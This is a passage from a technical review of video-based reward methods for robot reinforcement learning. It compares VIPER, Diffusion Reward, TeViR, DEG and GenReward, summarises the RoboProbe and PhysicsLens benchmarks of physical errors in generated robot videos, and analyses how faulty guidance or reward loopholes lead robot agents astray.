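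DEG seems to learn faster still. Liu and colleagues found that it did better than TeViR and RoboCLIP on 12 tasks with a budget of 500,000 steps, but they took the learning curves for those two methods from earlier work. Curves from separate experiments can differ for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as details of the learner. The budget was also a quarter of the one in TeViR's own tests, so the comparison measures early progress rather than final performance.

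DEG and TeViR share three authors. They know TeViR and have no reason to make it look bad, so unfair treatment of it is probably less likely. But the overlap also means that DEG's result isn't an independent check on TeViR.

### Adding video to a success signal

Many environments can signal success, and adding a video reward can help the agent reach its first success sooner. Huang and colleagues tested Diffusion Reward this way on ten tasks, giving every competing method the same sparse reward for success. That reward alone was enough for easy tasks, such as reaching a point or turning a dial. An exploration bonus helped with moderately hard tasks, such as pushing a mug under a coffee machine. Neither helped much with opening a door or hammering a nail with a robot hand, which has far more joints to control than a gripper. Diffusion Reward had its clearest advantage on these two tasks.

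After the same number of steps, the overall gains over the best competing methods were 38% in Meta-World and 35% with the hand. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If a competitor succeeded half the time, a 38% gain could mean a success rate of 69% or 88%.

Two further tests on the hammer task make the result more convincing. In one, the agent started with an image encoder pretrained on videos but received no video reward. It still struggled, so a better understanding of images doesn't fully explain the benefit of Diffusion Reward. In the other, Huang and colleagues reduced the number of expert videos from 50 per task to 10, and performance remained good.

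Without further training, the reward also helped on five Meta-World tasks that were missing from the expert videos, and it did better there than VIPER and the exploration bonus. A physical robot arm learned to press a button with the same kind of reward, but it learned only from recorded attempts, so the test did not measure how much practice the reward would save.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with TeViR+ on eight Meta-World tasks. The sparse reward was enough for closing a door, which the arm can do by hitting it. Opening one was much harder, because the arm has to grasp the knob before it pulls. Diffusion Reward learned to open doors and drawers but took longer than TeViR+. TeViR+'s results also varied less from run to run. With a sparse reward alone, the results depend heavily on how soon the agent succeeds by luck.

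On a physical arm, TeViR+ reached 100% success on two tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and pulling open a sliding compartment. With the sparse reward alone, success after the same number of steps was 65% on the first task and 90% on the second. A separate image classifier provided the success signal. The learner, HIL-SERL, lets a person step in and correct the robot during training, so the robot didn't learn from rewards alone. Chen and colleagues kept the amount of human help about equal in all runs, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

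For TeViR, Chen and colleagues report that average success rose by 49.1% in Meta-World and by 29.0% on the physical tasks. The 29.0% is a relative gain, since average success on the physical tasks rose from 77.5% with the sparse reward to 100% with TeViR+, an increase of 22.5 percentage points.

The figure of 49.1% comes from the same sentence, so it is probably relative too, but that doesn't fit well with the other results. If TeViR averaged about 90% without an environment reward, a relative gain of 49.1% would put the rival method at about 60%, which is high given that the rivals failed most of the tasks. A gain of 49.1 percentage points would be easier to believe. The figure may instead come from the tests with a sparse reward, where the rivals did better. Chen and colleagues describe both figures as gains without environment rewards, which is wrong for the physical tasks. The individual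 learning curves are safer to rely on than this average.

DEG+ had the most demanding baseline of this group, Meta-World's handwritten dense rewards. It matched them on most of the 16 tasks, which is close to the goal of the approach, to get a reward as good as an expert's from a handful of videos and a success signal. Liu and colleagues also report efficient learning on two physical tasks.

TADPoLe is the exception, because it made results worse on average when Luo, He and colleagues added it to the sparse reward. This may be because a general model represents "opening a drawer" too vaguely to guide a gripper.

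### Adding video to a dense reward

The main GenReward tests in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* start from Meta-World's handwritten dense reward and measure whether a goal video can improve on it. The *return*, or total reward in an episode, rose from 398 to 822 for picking an object out of a bin, from 193 to 582 for lifting one out of a hole, and from 154 to 814 for placing one on a shelf.

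These are large gains, but a doubled return doesn't mean the robot succeeds twice as often. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, so an agent can raise its return by grasping the object sooner and still fail to put it in the right place. The main results are averages over 10 episodes, which reflect variation between attempts, but retraining the same agent from scratch might give quite different results.

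Success rates from two other tasks are easier to interpret. With DrQ-v2 as the learner, GenReward raised the success rate for opening a door with a robot hand from 60% to 90%. On a simple reaching task with a plain success signal and a limited number of steps, the success rate rose from 25% to 85%.

### The same methods in other hands

The researchers who ran the tests so far wanted one of the methods to win. They know how to adjust its settings and probably spend more time on it than on the alternatives, so it is useful to see how each method does when somebody else runs it.

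VIPER does much worse than Diffusion Reward. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it also fell behind AMP and a plain exploration bonus, even though they gave it the sparse reward too. Escontrela and colleagues, however, had found VIPER clearly better than AMP. Huang and colleagues suspect that VIPER's log-probabilities differ so much in size between tasks that they outweigh the exploration bonus. Standardising the rewards improved VIPER, especially at pushing the mug and turning a pen, but it stayed behind Diffusion Reward. It seems that VIPER can work well but needs more careful tuning than its original results suggest.

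The same then happened to Diffusion Reward. The supplement to *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* compares Diffusion Reward with GenReward on four tasks, all with DrQ-v2. The first two rows show returns and the last two show success rates in percent.

| Task | Environment reward alone | RoboCLIP | Diffusion Reward | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated body walks | 640 ± 74 | 695 ± 94 | 28 ± 2 | 782 ± 110 |
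| Simulated body stands on one leg | 646 ± 161 | 589 ± 44 | 776 ± 58 | 821 ± 96 |
| Robot hand opens a door | 60 ± 20 | 70 ± 20 | 0 ± 0 | 90 ± 10 |
| Robot arm reaches a point | 25 ± 5 | 45 ± 5 | 60 ± 10 | 85 ± 5 |

The agent scored 28 on the walking task, so adding Diffusion Reward to a reward that already worked almost stopped the agent from learning. The supplement doesn't explain why. The background changes in this test, which should make the next frame harder to predict, but it also changes in the standing task, where Diffusion Reward did well. One possible reason is that a body standing still is easy to predict, which suits the standing task but not the walking one.

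The door task is more troubling, because opening a door with this robot hand was one of Diffusion Reward's best results in its own paper. The agents in that paper had a sparse reward. The agents here had a dense one, which is more informative, so their complete failure is hard to explain. The settings may account for the difference, since Huang and colleagues had to change the balance between the video term and the exploration bonus even for one of their own tasks.

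Some outside tests support the original results. Chen and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, found that Diffusion Reward helped agents learn to open doors and drawers when combined with a sparse reward. The table also shows an improvement over the environment reward on the reaching task. TADPoLe was consistently weak with robot arms. In GenReward's main tests, it did worse than the other methods, and on the bin task its gripper never touched the object.

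The small number of runs adds to the uncertainty. Suppose two equally good methods each give an agent a 50% chance of learning the task completely in any training run, and otherwise the agent learns nothing. With three runs each, their measured success rates have a 22% chance of differing by 67 percentage points or more. An average over eight or more tasks is much more reliable than the curve for any single task, but many of the most striking claims concern single tasks.

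### Does the content of the video matter?

Even a repeatable improvement doesn't prove that the agent learned from the video's content, because extra reward can also help just by keeping the agent moving. A control that bases the reward on a video of an unrelated task would help separate these effects. GenReward lacks this control, which would be just as useful for the other methods.

The experiments on VIPER, Diffusion Reward, XIPER and TeViR don't include it either. Chen and colleagues came closest when they replaced some of TeViR's eight frames with irrelevant or out-of-order ones. With two bad frames, success on two tasks fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. The content clearly matters to some extent, but part of the drop may come from TeViR's limit on progress, since one frame that the agent can never match could keep it from advancing through the rest of the video.

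By contrast, Diffusion Reward's video model helped on unseen tasks, even though it had learned only from other tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained AMP on closing a door and used it as a reward for opening a drawer. To their surprise, it worked fairly well, though not as well as Diffusion Reward. They suggest that AMP had learned to recognise an arm reaching for an object, which is useful for both tasks. If so, some of the benefit of a video reward may come from encouraging general behaviour, such as moving towards the object, which could be learned from videos of almost any manipulation task.

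GenReward falls somewhere in between. On the walking task, a random frame from the goal video gave only about a sixth of the improvement of the selected frame, but even a random frame shows the right kind of body. Scores were similar for videos produced by a camera (784) and by a model (782), though both varied widely. Testing a video of an unrelated task wouldn't take much more work than the experiments the researchers have already run.

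### What the step count leaves out

A count of environment steps leaves out the work of obtaining the expert videos, adapting the video model, generating any guidance videos and computing the rewards.

For the simulated bodies and the Atari games, VIPER's expert videos came from agents already trained with the true reward. Including their training, VIPER would need more steps than training an agent with the true reward directly. Outside such experiments, the videos would have to come from somewhere else. For TeViR's physical tasks, people steered the robot by remote control to record the expert videos. A laboratory with such recordings could also consider training a policy to copy them.

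The amount of footage can be small. Diffusion Reward's expert videos for all seven Meta-World tasks add up to 5,039 frames, or about 36 per video.

Adapting a large video model can take more compute than training the agent. GenReward's fine-tuning took a week on 16 processors, or 2,688 processor-hours. That is about 540 processor-hours for each of the five main tasks, while training one agent for a million steps took 106 hours. The two figures may refer to different hardware, so the ratio is only approximate. The fine-tuned model can be reused for further tasks, which would reduce the compute per task.

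Computing the reward adds relatively little training time. On GenReward's pick-and-place task, training took 102 hours with the dense reward alone, 106 with GenReward, 109 with Diffusion Reward and 119 with RoboCLIP. Escontrela and colleagues also report only a small slowdown for VIPER when they computed the rewards for many steps in parallel.

DEG's main bottleneck is generating a new guidance video for every episode. If an episode lasts 250 steps, a budget of 500,000 steps requires 2,000 videos. DreamGen, which usually uses the same family of video models, needed about 20 processor-minutes per clip. At that rate, DEG's videos for a single task would take about 28 days on one processor. The episode length is an assumption and DreamGen's clips differ from DEG's, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

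Generating videos just to save steps in a simulator is poor value, because a million extra steps may cost less than the videos. On a physical robot, each step takes real time, wears out the hardware and often requires somebody to watch, so generating videos on a rented processor could be much cheaper than another week of practice. So far, the evidence for such savings comes from four physical tasks, two with TeViR+ and two with DEG.

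## How often do generated videos break physics or miss the task?

An agent's success rate is a poor measure of the guidance video because it also depends on the learner and the reward formula. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 assess generated robot videos directly. For *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 761 videos from five generators for five kinds of physical error. For *PhysicsLens*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated videos reflect properties that a camera can't see, such as weight. In both, the generators received a starting image and a task description, much as DEG's generator does.

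### Kinds of error

The first three rows of this table are forms of off-task guidance. Most of the others are forms of physically implausible guidance.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong task or object | The robot reaches for something other than the object in the instruction |
| Wrong performer | A human hand enters the picture and does the task while the robot stands still |
| Unfinished task | The robot barely moves |
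| Impossible robot | A forearm stretches, or an elbow bends the wrong way |
| Movement without contact | A glass slides across the table untouched |
| Solid objects overlapping | A robot's hand passes through a tape dispenser |
| Objects appearing or vanishing | A second cup appears next to the first |
| Objects changing shape | A rigid cup bends as the gripper closes on it |
| Hidden property missing | Tea described as being as thick as molasses pours like water |
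| Blur and drift | The drawer handle loses its edges, or the scene gradually changes |

In PhysicsLens, 66% of the videos with a physical error had more than one type. Some errors are more likely in long videos. Mei and colleagues note that video models have particular trouble following instructions in them.

A video with none of these errors may still be useless to a particular robot. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *From Video to Control*, point out that a robot may be unable to carry out a visually accurate prediction. For example, the drawer might be out of its reach or the motion too fast for its motors.

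### RoboProbe: physical errors in 761 videos

Yang, Ni and colleagues took 239 tasks from 12 public robot datasets. The tasks include picking up objects, pressing buttons, pouring and using tools, and the robots range from single arms to humanoids. They gave each video generator the first frame of a real recording and a text prompt. Three of the generators (ABot-PhysWorld, Cosmos 2.5 and Cosmos3 Nano) are designed for robotics and other physical applications, while HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Wan2.2 5B are general video generators. Two annotators labelled every video separately and then discussed their disagreements.

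The table shows the percentage of each generator's videos in which annotators found each type of error. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Generator | Object moves without contact | Object appears, doubles or vanishes | Solids overlap | Robot changes shape | Object changes shape | Free of all five, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
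| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 | 8.3 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 | 44.4 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 | 17.6 |

The most common error for every generator is that the robot changes shape. Across the five generators, this happens in 480 of the 640 videos assessed for it (75%). Objects move without contact in 41% of videos and change shape in 36%.

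The last column sets an upper limit on the share of fully plausible videos. If the robot changes shape in 73.8% of Cosmos3 Nano's videos, at most 26.2% can be free of all five errors, and the true share is probably lower because some of the rest have other errors. Yang, Ni and colleagues also average the five error rates into an overall error rate for each generator. Cosmos3 Nano's is 28.1%, but this doesn't mean that the other 71.9% of its videos are plausible.

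These figures don't measure how serious the errors are. A forearm that bulges for a few frames counts the same as one that melts. A humanoid also has more parts that can go wrong. The annotators labelled up to eight on a humanoid seen from its own viewpoint and three on a single arm. The annotators agreed least often about the robot's shape, giving the same label to 85.7% of videos before discussion, compared with 94.6% for objects that appear or vanish. A clip with a slightly distorted forearm could still show correctly how a drawer opens. A drawer that opens by itself is a more serious error, because it removes the part of the task that the robot has to learn.

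In other respects, the test conditions favored the generators. A reviewer kept only starting images in which the robot was clearly lit and large enough to see, and shortened long instructions to one or two actions. The figures for the robot's shape also exclude 95 videos in which another arm or a human hand did the task. The same models would probably give worse guidance to a robot in a cluttered kitchen.

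The generators designed for physical applications made fewer errors with contact, overlapping solids and vanishing objects than the general ones. But Cosmos 2.5 was barely better on contact than HunyuanVideo 1.5, a general generator, and Cosmos3 Nano's low error rates include 109 tasks that the general generators didn't attempt. Robots changed shape least often in HunyuanVideo 1.5's videos, so training for physical applications doesn't seem to reduce all types of error equally.

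RoboProbe offers some evidence about missed tasks, though it wasn't designed to count them. In 123 of the 884 videos with usable contact labels (14%), the robot never approached the correct object or never set it in motion. The share among generated videos may be somewhat higher, because the 884 include 130 real recordings. The count also leaves out videos in which the robot started on the right object but didn't finish the task.

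### PhysicsLens: videos that look right

Milkey, Sagar and colleagues wrote 80 prompts whose descriptions matched the starting image. For 30 of them, they wrote a second version that kept the image and task but changed a physical property, for example by saying that an ordinary teapot contained tea as thick as molasses. The other properties they changed were an object's weight, how easily it deformed and the surface of a table.

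Of 439 usable videos made by four generators, with one attempt per prompt, only 106 (24%) had no physical error. Annotators rated the visible physics from 1 to 4 and recorded whether the robot completed the task. If the prompt included a hidden property, they also rated from 1 to 4 how well the video reflected it.

Of the 119 videos with a hidden property, 47 looked mostly or fully plausible. In 34 of those (72%), the stated property was mostly or completely missing. All four generators made at least one plausible-looking video in which the thick tea poured like an ordinary liquid, and one of these received the highest plausibility rating.

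One generator, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34 videos. Its robots often stayed nearly still, which looks plausible but shows little about how heavy or sticky anything is. MAGI completed 6.7% of the tasks in this group. Milkey and colleagues note that a low rating can mean either that a video contradicted the property or that it never showed an action that would reveal it. Without MAGI, the property was missing from 13 of 26 plausible videos (50%). This is a fairer estimate for videos in which something happens, but it is based on few videos, each rated by one annotator.

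Of the 28 videos that reflected the property, 15 were physically implausible. In one, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed in place, but the robot's hand passed through it. Only 13 of the 119 videos, about 11%, were both plausible and consistent with the description.

RoboProbe and PhysicsLens rank the generators somewhat differently. Cosmos3 Nano had a lower average error rate than HunyuanVideo 1.5 in RoboProbe, but lower plausibility ratings in PhysicsLens (2.20 against 2.62 on the ordinary prompts). Wan2.2 did worse than both in each benchmark. The benchmarks use different tasks and rating methods, so a generator's rank on one may not predict how well it will do with a new robot.

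### What a plausible video leaves out about force

A camera records movement, but the same movement can require very different forces. To keep a box sliding across a level table at a steady speed, a robot has to push with a force

F = μ · m · g

where μ is the friction coefficient between box and table, m is the mass of the box and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ at 0.3, a half-kilogram box needs about 1.5 newtons and a ten-kilogram box about 29. A video of the box sliding steadily could be accurate for either one. A robot that copied the movement while pushing with 5 newtons would move the light box and leave the heavy one where it was.

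Gripping has the same problem. Two fingers that hold a cup from the sides need a combined friction force at least equal to the cup's weight, so each finger has to press with at least

N = m · g / (2μ)

For a half-kilogram cup, this force is about 8 newtons if μ is 0.3 and about 25 if the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.1. The cup and the position of the fingers may look the same in the video in both cases. A guidance video can therefore show correctly where the gripper should go but give almost no information about how hard it should squeeze.

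Weight and grip sometimes have visible effects. A heavy box may start moving later, and a cup may slip if the grip is too weak. But the generator needs information about the weight or the wet surface to show these effects, and the starting image may not reveal either. PhysicsLens suggests that adding this information to the prompt often isn't enough.

### Does the video show the requested task?

Jang and colleagues created DreamGen Bench to test how well video models follow instructions for robots and whether their videos obey physics. It includes new objects, behaviours and surroundings. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen-RobotWorld video model for robots, uses the benchmark to compare six models on a humanoid. The scores below are averages over the three parts of the test, and the best possible score is 1.

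| Model | Instruction following | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| LVP | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| WoW | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Vidar | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.71 |

If these are pass rates, the best model fails to follow the instruction in about one in nine videos, and two of the models fail in about one in three. GigaWorld follows instructions best but has the second-lowest physics score, so a video that shows the right task may still break physics. The developers tested their own model, and a vision-language model judged whether the videos followed the instructions, so small differences in scores mean little.

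Larger models don't necessarily follow instructions better. *Kairos* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter video model matched the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos3 Nano on the robot tasks in the WorldModelBench benchmark.

Human annotators in PhysicsLens found that, with the hidden-property prompts, HunyuanVideo 1.5 completed 72.4% of the tasks and Cosmos3 Nano completed 66.7%. On the same prompts, they rated the plausibility of Cosmos3 Nano's videos at an average of 2.07 out of 4, where 2 means "mostly implausible". Many of its videos must therefore have reached the requested result in physically impossible ways. This is a particular danger for methods that check only the last frame of a guidance video.

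Jang and colleagues found that video models that scored higher on their benchmark also produced better training data for robots. The benchmark is therefore useful for choosing a generator, but it doesn't show which of that generator's videos are wrong.

General physics benchmarks are less informative here. Physics-IQ, for example, compares generated videos with recordings of real events, but Milkey and colleagues note that it isn't designed for robotics and doesn't test properties stated only in the prompt. A model could predict a rolling ball well and still make errors when a gripper closes on a handle.

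### Why the errors occur

Diffusion models are usually trained to minimize the squared error of their noise predictions. This loss has no separate penalty for physical mistakes, such as a drawer that moves too early. Such a mistake affects the loss only by changing the picture, and that change can be tiny.

Suppose a drawer is already moving while a gap covering 40 pixels separates the gripper from the handle for five frames. In a clip of 100 frames, each 256 by 256 pixels, the gap covers 200 of about 6.6 million pixels, or 0.003%. Most models work on compressed video, so the exact share would differ, but a blurred background could easily affect the training loss more than a missing contact. The model can still learn that grippers move drawers, because this helps it predict the drawer's later positions. But training does much less to correct small errors in when and where contact happens.

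The contact between the hand and the object is also hard to see. Yang, Ni and colleagues measured how much of the object the robot's hand covered in 802 real and generated videos. In 55% of the videos, the hand hid at least a fifth of the object at some point, and in 30% it hid at least half. If training videos are similar, a model often has to infer what happens between the fingers and the object from what is visible before and after.

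Video models also have trouble with hidden properties, such as weight and thickness, for a related reason. In ordinary videos, appearance is often a good guide to physics, since large objects tend to be heavy and wet surfaces tend to be slippery. A model can therefore predict most training videos well while making little use of written descriptions of weight or thickness. Milkey and colleagues wrote prompts in which the text and the appearance implied different outcomes, and the videos often showed the outcome that the appearance implied.

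The robot is probably unfamiliar too, which would explain why Wan2.1, before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, recognised objects but failed to model how the arm could move. This fits RoboProbe's finding that robots changing shape are the most common error. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain why HunyuanVideo 1.5, a general model, distorted robots less often than the three models designed for physical applications. Perhaps its robots moved less, but the published error rates don't show whether they did.

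### What fine-tuning repairs

The video models behind DEG and DreamGen were fine-tuned on the robot used in each study, whereas RoboProbe tested generators as released. RoboProbe's error rates therefore can't be applied directly to DEG, whose generator only has to show a familiar arm, table and object in slightly different positions. DEG's generator probably makes errors much less often, but Liu and colleagues don't report a rate.

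Their direct evidence is a side-by-side comparison of real and generated frames for two tasks, opening the simulated drawer and stacking cubes with a physical arm. From these, they conclude that the fine-tuned model reproduces how the robot does the task, with some remaining noise in sharpness and detail. Frames like these can show that the gripper goes behind the handle, but not how often it misses in other videos or whether the drawer starts moving a few frames too early.

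The success of DEG's agents is indirect evidence that the guidance was usually good enough, but it doesn't measure how accurate the guidance was, because an agent can learn from a video that contains some errors. Video Policy's much lower success rate without fine-tuning is also indirect evidence, because it doesn't show which errors fine-tuning removed.

DEG's prompts also state physical rules. The prompt for the drawer task specifies that the drawer doesn't move until the arm touches it, and the prompt for pressing a button behind a wall adds that the arm can't pass through the wall. Liu and colleagues don't compare videos made with and without these rules, so it is unclear whether the rules help. The PhysicsLens results are a reason to doubt that they do, although a rule that agrees with ordinary experience may be easier to follow than one that contradicts the picture.

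When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned video models for DreamGen, they scored how well the generated videos followed instructions and obeyed physics to decide whether a model had adapted to the robot. The best amount of fine-tuning differed for each combination of model and data. They chose low-rank adaptation partly to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from internet video. More training on video of the robot is therefore not always better, since a model that has only seen the robot pick things up still needs its general knowledge to show it pouring or ironing.

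Even a video model adapted to its task can make enough errors that its output needs checking. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) fine-tunes Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on automatically collected robot data, but still replays all the resulting movements in a simulator and discards those that are physically inconsistent. DEG has no comparable check before it uses a guidance video to determine the reward. If it needs about 2,000 videos for one task, as estimated earlier, an error rate of 5% would give the agent about 100 faulty videos.

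## What does an agent learn when the guidance is wrong?

The harm from faulty guidance videos depends on whether their errors are consistent and whether the agent can reproduce what they show. A robot arm can't reproduce a video in which a drawer opens without being touched, but it can match a video of the wrong drawer being opened and earn the full reward for doing the wrong task.

### Deliberately damaged videos

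Chen and colleagues tested this most directly by deliberately damaging TeViR's guidance videos. They trained agents on two Meta-World tasks, pressing a handle from the side and closing a window, without any reward from the environment. For comparison, they damaged the videos in the same ways for UniPi, which converts frames directly into commands.

One test used TeViR videos with irrelevant or out-of-order frames inserted. Each video has only eight frames, so an error rate of 12.5% means one wrong frame and 25% means two. The table shows success rates.

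| Method | Task | No wrong frames | One in eight wrong | Two in eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeViR | Press handle | 100% | 86.7% | 26.7% |
| TeViR | Close window | 96.7% | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| UniPi | Press handle | 100% | 40% | 16.7% |
| UniPi | Close window | 96.7% | 10% | 0% |

TeViR performed much better than UniPi with one wrong frame. With two wrong frames, its lead on the handle task shrank to 10 percentage points, or three attempts in 30.

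The TeViR figures are averages over three training runs, so 33.3% could mean that each of the three agents closed the window a third of the time, or that one agent learned the task and the other two never did.

In the other test, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the videos and measured it by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). The percentages in the column headings give the typical size of the noise relative to the picture.

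| Method | Task | 30 dB (3%) | 25 dB (6%) | 20 dB (10%) | 15 dB (18%) | 10 dB (32%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeViR | Press handle | 100% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 6.7% |
| TeViR | Close window | 93.3% | 90% | 90% | 73.3% | 56.7% |
| UniPi | Press handle | 90% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UniPi | Close window | 83.3% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 20 dB, UniPi failed every time, while TeViR still succeeded in at least 90% of attempts. The comparison somewhat favours TeViR, because its agents had up to 2 million steps of practice, whereas UniPi had none and ran its commands open-loop, without camera feedback. The results show that practice can compensate for damaged guidance, but not how well UniPi would have done with that feedback.

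### Why practice tolerates some damage

Chen and colleagues attribute TeViR's tolerance of wrong guidance to trial and error, through which the agent can learn to finish the task from a poor position. How each method uses the frames probably matters too.

Suppose the noise is unrelated to the picture and its relative size is n. The cosine similarity between a clean image and a noisy copy is then about

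1 / √(1 + n²)

The similarity is 0.995 with 10% noise and 0.95 with 32%, both well above TeViR's match threshold of 0.8 for both tasks. The noise also lowers the similarity scores of good and bad positions by roughly the same proportion, so a better position still gets a higher reward.

UniPi's inverse dynamics model depends on the difference between neighbouring frames, which is much smaller than the frames themselves. Suppose the arm's movement changes the picture by 10% of its magnitude. If each frame has 10% noise, the noise in their difference is about 14%, which is larger than the change the model has to detect.

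This calculation treats the images as lists of pixels, while TeViR compares compressed images. At 10 dB, the formula predicts only a mild loss, but TeViR almost stopped learning to press the handle, so the compression may amplify the noise.

A wrong frame does a different kind of damage, because it can stop TeViR's limit on progress from advancing. If frame 3 shows something the agent can never match, the agent can't get credit for frames 4 to 6, however well it works. Its best reward from the frames it can match is close to 1 + 0.125 × 2 = 1.25 per step, for staying at frame 2. If it continues with the task and its similarity to frame 2 falls to 0.7, it earns only 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95.

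The bonus for matching the final frame is still available, because it doesn't depend on the earlier frames. An agent that finishes the task might earn 0.6 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.85 per step, more than it gets for waiting. But it has to find that reward by exploring, much as it would with a sparse reward, though from a more useful position than the start of the episode.

This may explain why a second wrong frame hurts so much. If the wrong frames fall at random among the seven after the starting image, a single wrong frame falls at frame 4 on average, while the earlier of two falls between frames 2 and 3. The chance that the final frame is wrong also doubles, from 14% to 29%. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the wrong frames were in the same positions in every episode. If the positions varied, the agent could learn each stage from episodes where that stage's frames were intact.

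### A convincing video of the wrong thing

In both tests, most of the video still showed the right task. Neither test included a coherent, realistic video of the wrong task, which could be more harmful than a badly distorted one. Suppose the instruction is to open the top drawer and the video shows the arm opening the bottom one. Each frame follows from the last, so the agent can match them all in order and collect the bonus at the end. With practice, it gets better at opening the bottom drawer. If it happens to open the top drawer, it gets less reward and learns not to do that again.

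The effect of wrong videos depends on how often they occur and whether they follow a pattern. TeViR and DEG use the guidance video to compute the reward, while the policy acts on the camera images and has no direct way to tell which video it got. Suppose the task is to open the top drawer, and the agent earns 2.7 per step for doing what the video shows and 1.0 for doing something else. If a random 5% of the videos show the bottom drawer, an agent that always opens the top drawer averages about 2.6 per step, and one that always opens the bottom drawer averages about 1.1. Opening the top drawer still earns much more, so the bad videos only make the reward noisier.

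Now suppose the video model makes this mistake whenever a cup stands in front of the top drawer. The agent can see the cup, so it can learn to open the top drawer when the cup is absent and the bottom drawer when it is there. The policy would then fail every time in one kind of scene, even with an overall error rate of only 5%. This seems realistic, because PhysicsLens found that video models often follow the appearance of a scene when it conflicts with the prompt, and the same appearance is likely to cause the same mistake again.

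A physically impossible video can also teach an agent the wrong behavior if the agent can produce images similar enough to it. For example, the video may show a drawer sliding open by itself while the gripper moves backwards next to it without holding the handle. A real gripper can make the same movement while the drawer stays shut. If the arm takes up much more of the picture than the drawer, this movement could match the video closely enough to earn most of the reward.

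Even undamaged videos can lead to a milder version of this problem. On several tasks, TeViR's agents never reached 100% success without the environment's success signal. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents settled for approximating the generated frames, which may not cover every situation or show the best solution.

The supplement to *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* includes a test that comes closer to coherent but impossible guidance, using goal videos for the pick-and-place task in which objects teleported. GenReward's agent reached a return of 574 with these videos, compared with 796 with normal ones and 454 with the dense environment reward alone. The impossible videos gave about a third of the usual benefit. However, this agent also had the environment reward, so it was at little risk of learning a different task. The result may not carry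 over to TeViR or DEG, where the video can be the only source of information about the goal.

### When good videos lead to a bad score

A video-score reward can still favour the wrong behaviour, although it doesn't use a guidance video. Escontrela and colleagues found several examples while developing VIPER, even with good expert videos.

The robot-arm agents that barely moved had learned to exploit how predictable a still picture is. Escontrela and colleagues suspect this happened because the environment takes many control steps per second and the arm accelerates slowly at the start of the expert videos, so neighbouring frames look almost the same.

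Differences between consecutive frames can be smaller than a pixel. In an invented but plausible example, a 64-pixel-wide image covers one metre, so each pixel covers about 16 millimetres. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second, filmed at 20 frames per second, travels 5 millimetres between frames, or a third of a pixel. A model can predict such frames very well by assuming that nothing moves. Over four frames, the arm travels 20 millimetres, which is more than a pixel. Training the model on every fourth frame and computing the rewards at the same spacing fixed the problem, because standing still no longer looked like expert behaviour.

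Escontrela and colleagues saw a similar result when they replaced VIPER's video model with one based on a method called BYOL. This model predicts an encoding of future images and gives a higher reward when its predictions are more accurate. Agents trained with it often ended up in a stationary pose that earned a high reward. This is a very simple form of reward hacking, because the easiest way for an agent to make the future predictable is to stay still.

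The erratic Pong agents had a different problem. The scoreboard showed a digit that had never appeared there in the model's training videos. Suppose this digit takes up two of the frame's 256 codes, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.001. Those two codes alone would lower the reward by about 14, which is probably far more than the difference in reward between a good and a bad paddle movement. The digit also stays on the screen after the point ends, when the agent can do nothing about it. Masking the scoreboard fixes this, but someone has to know in advance which part of the picture is irrelevant.

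Escontrela and colleagues report that in the game Breakout, VIPER's video model can lose the ball if it compresses each image into too small a grid of codes. In a 64-by-64 image, an 8-by-8 grid has one code for every 64 pixels, while the ball is about a pixel across. If the ball disappears in compression, the reward can't depend on whether the paddle hits it. The agent might then learn to move the paddle like an expert without paying attention to the ball.

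A finer grid keeps more detail. VIPER's Atari model used 16 by 16 codes per frame, which raises the number of codes in a 16-frame sequence from 1,024 to 4,096. The model may then have to work with fewer frames, and Escontrela and colleagues warn that a short history makes the agent short-sighted. They list this trade-off as a limitation and don't offer a general fix. For a robot, the equivalent of the ball might be the narrow gap between a gripper and a handle.

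Diffusion Reward can also mislead an agent. Huang and colleagues warn that the agent may get stuck in a local optimum if the video score dominates its reward. Adding a reward from the environment may not keep the agent on task. GenReward reports that an agent trained on the bin-picking task with both Diffusion Reward and a dense reward grasped the puck and then moved it away from the target. One possible reason is that carrying an object smoothly looks like expert behavior wherever the object goes.

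### Loopholes in the matching formulas

TeViR's and DEG's formulas also make reward hacking possible. The analysis below applies the published formulas to invented similarity values, so it shows what an agent could gain in principle, not what researchers have measured.

Under TeViR, an agent that waits at a matched frame keeps receiving reward. In the earlier example, it got 1.35 per step at frame 4 and could get about 1.48 at frame 5. If it tries to move on and knocks the object out of place, it might match only frame 2, with a similarity of 0.80, and get 1.05 per step for the rest of the episode. The agent would risk losing 0.30 per step to gain about 0.13, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 71% of the time, which is rare for an agent early in training.

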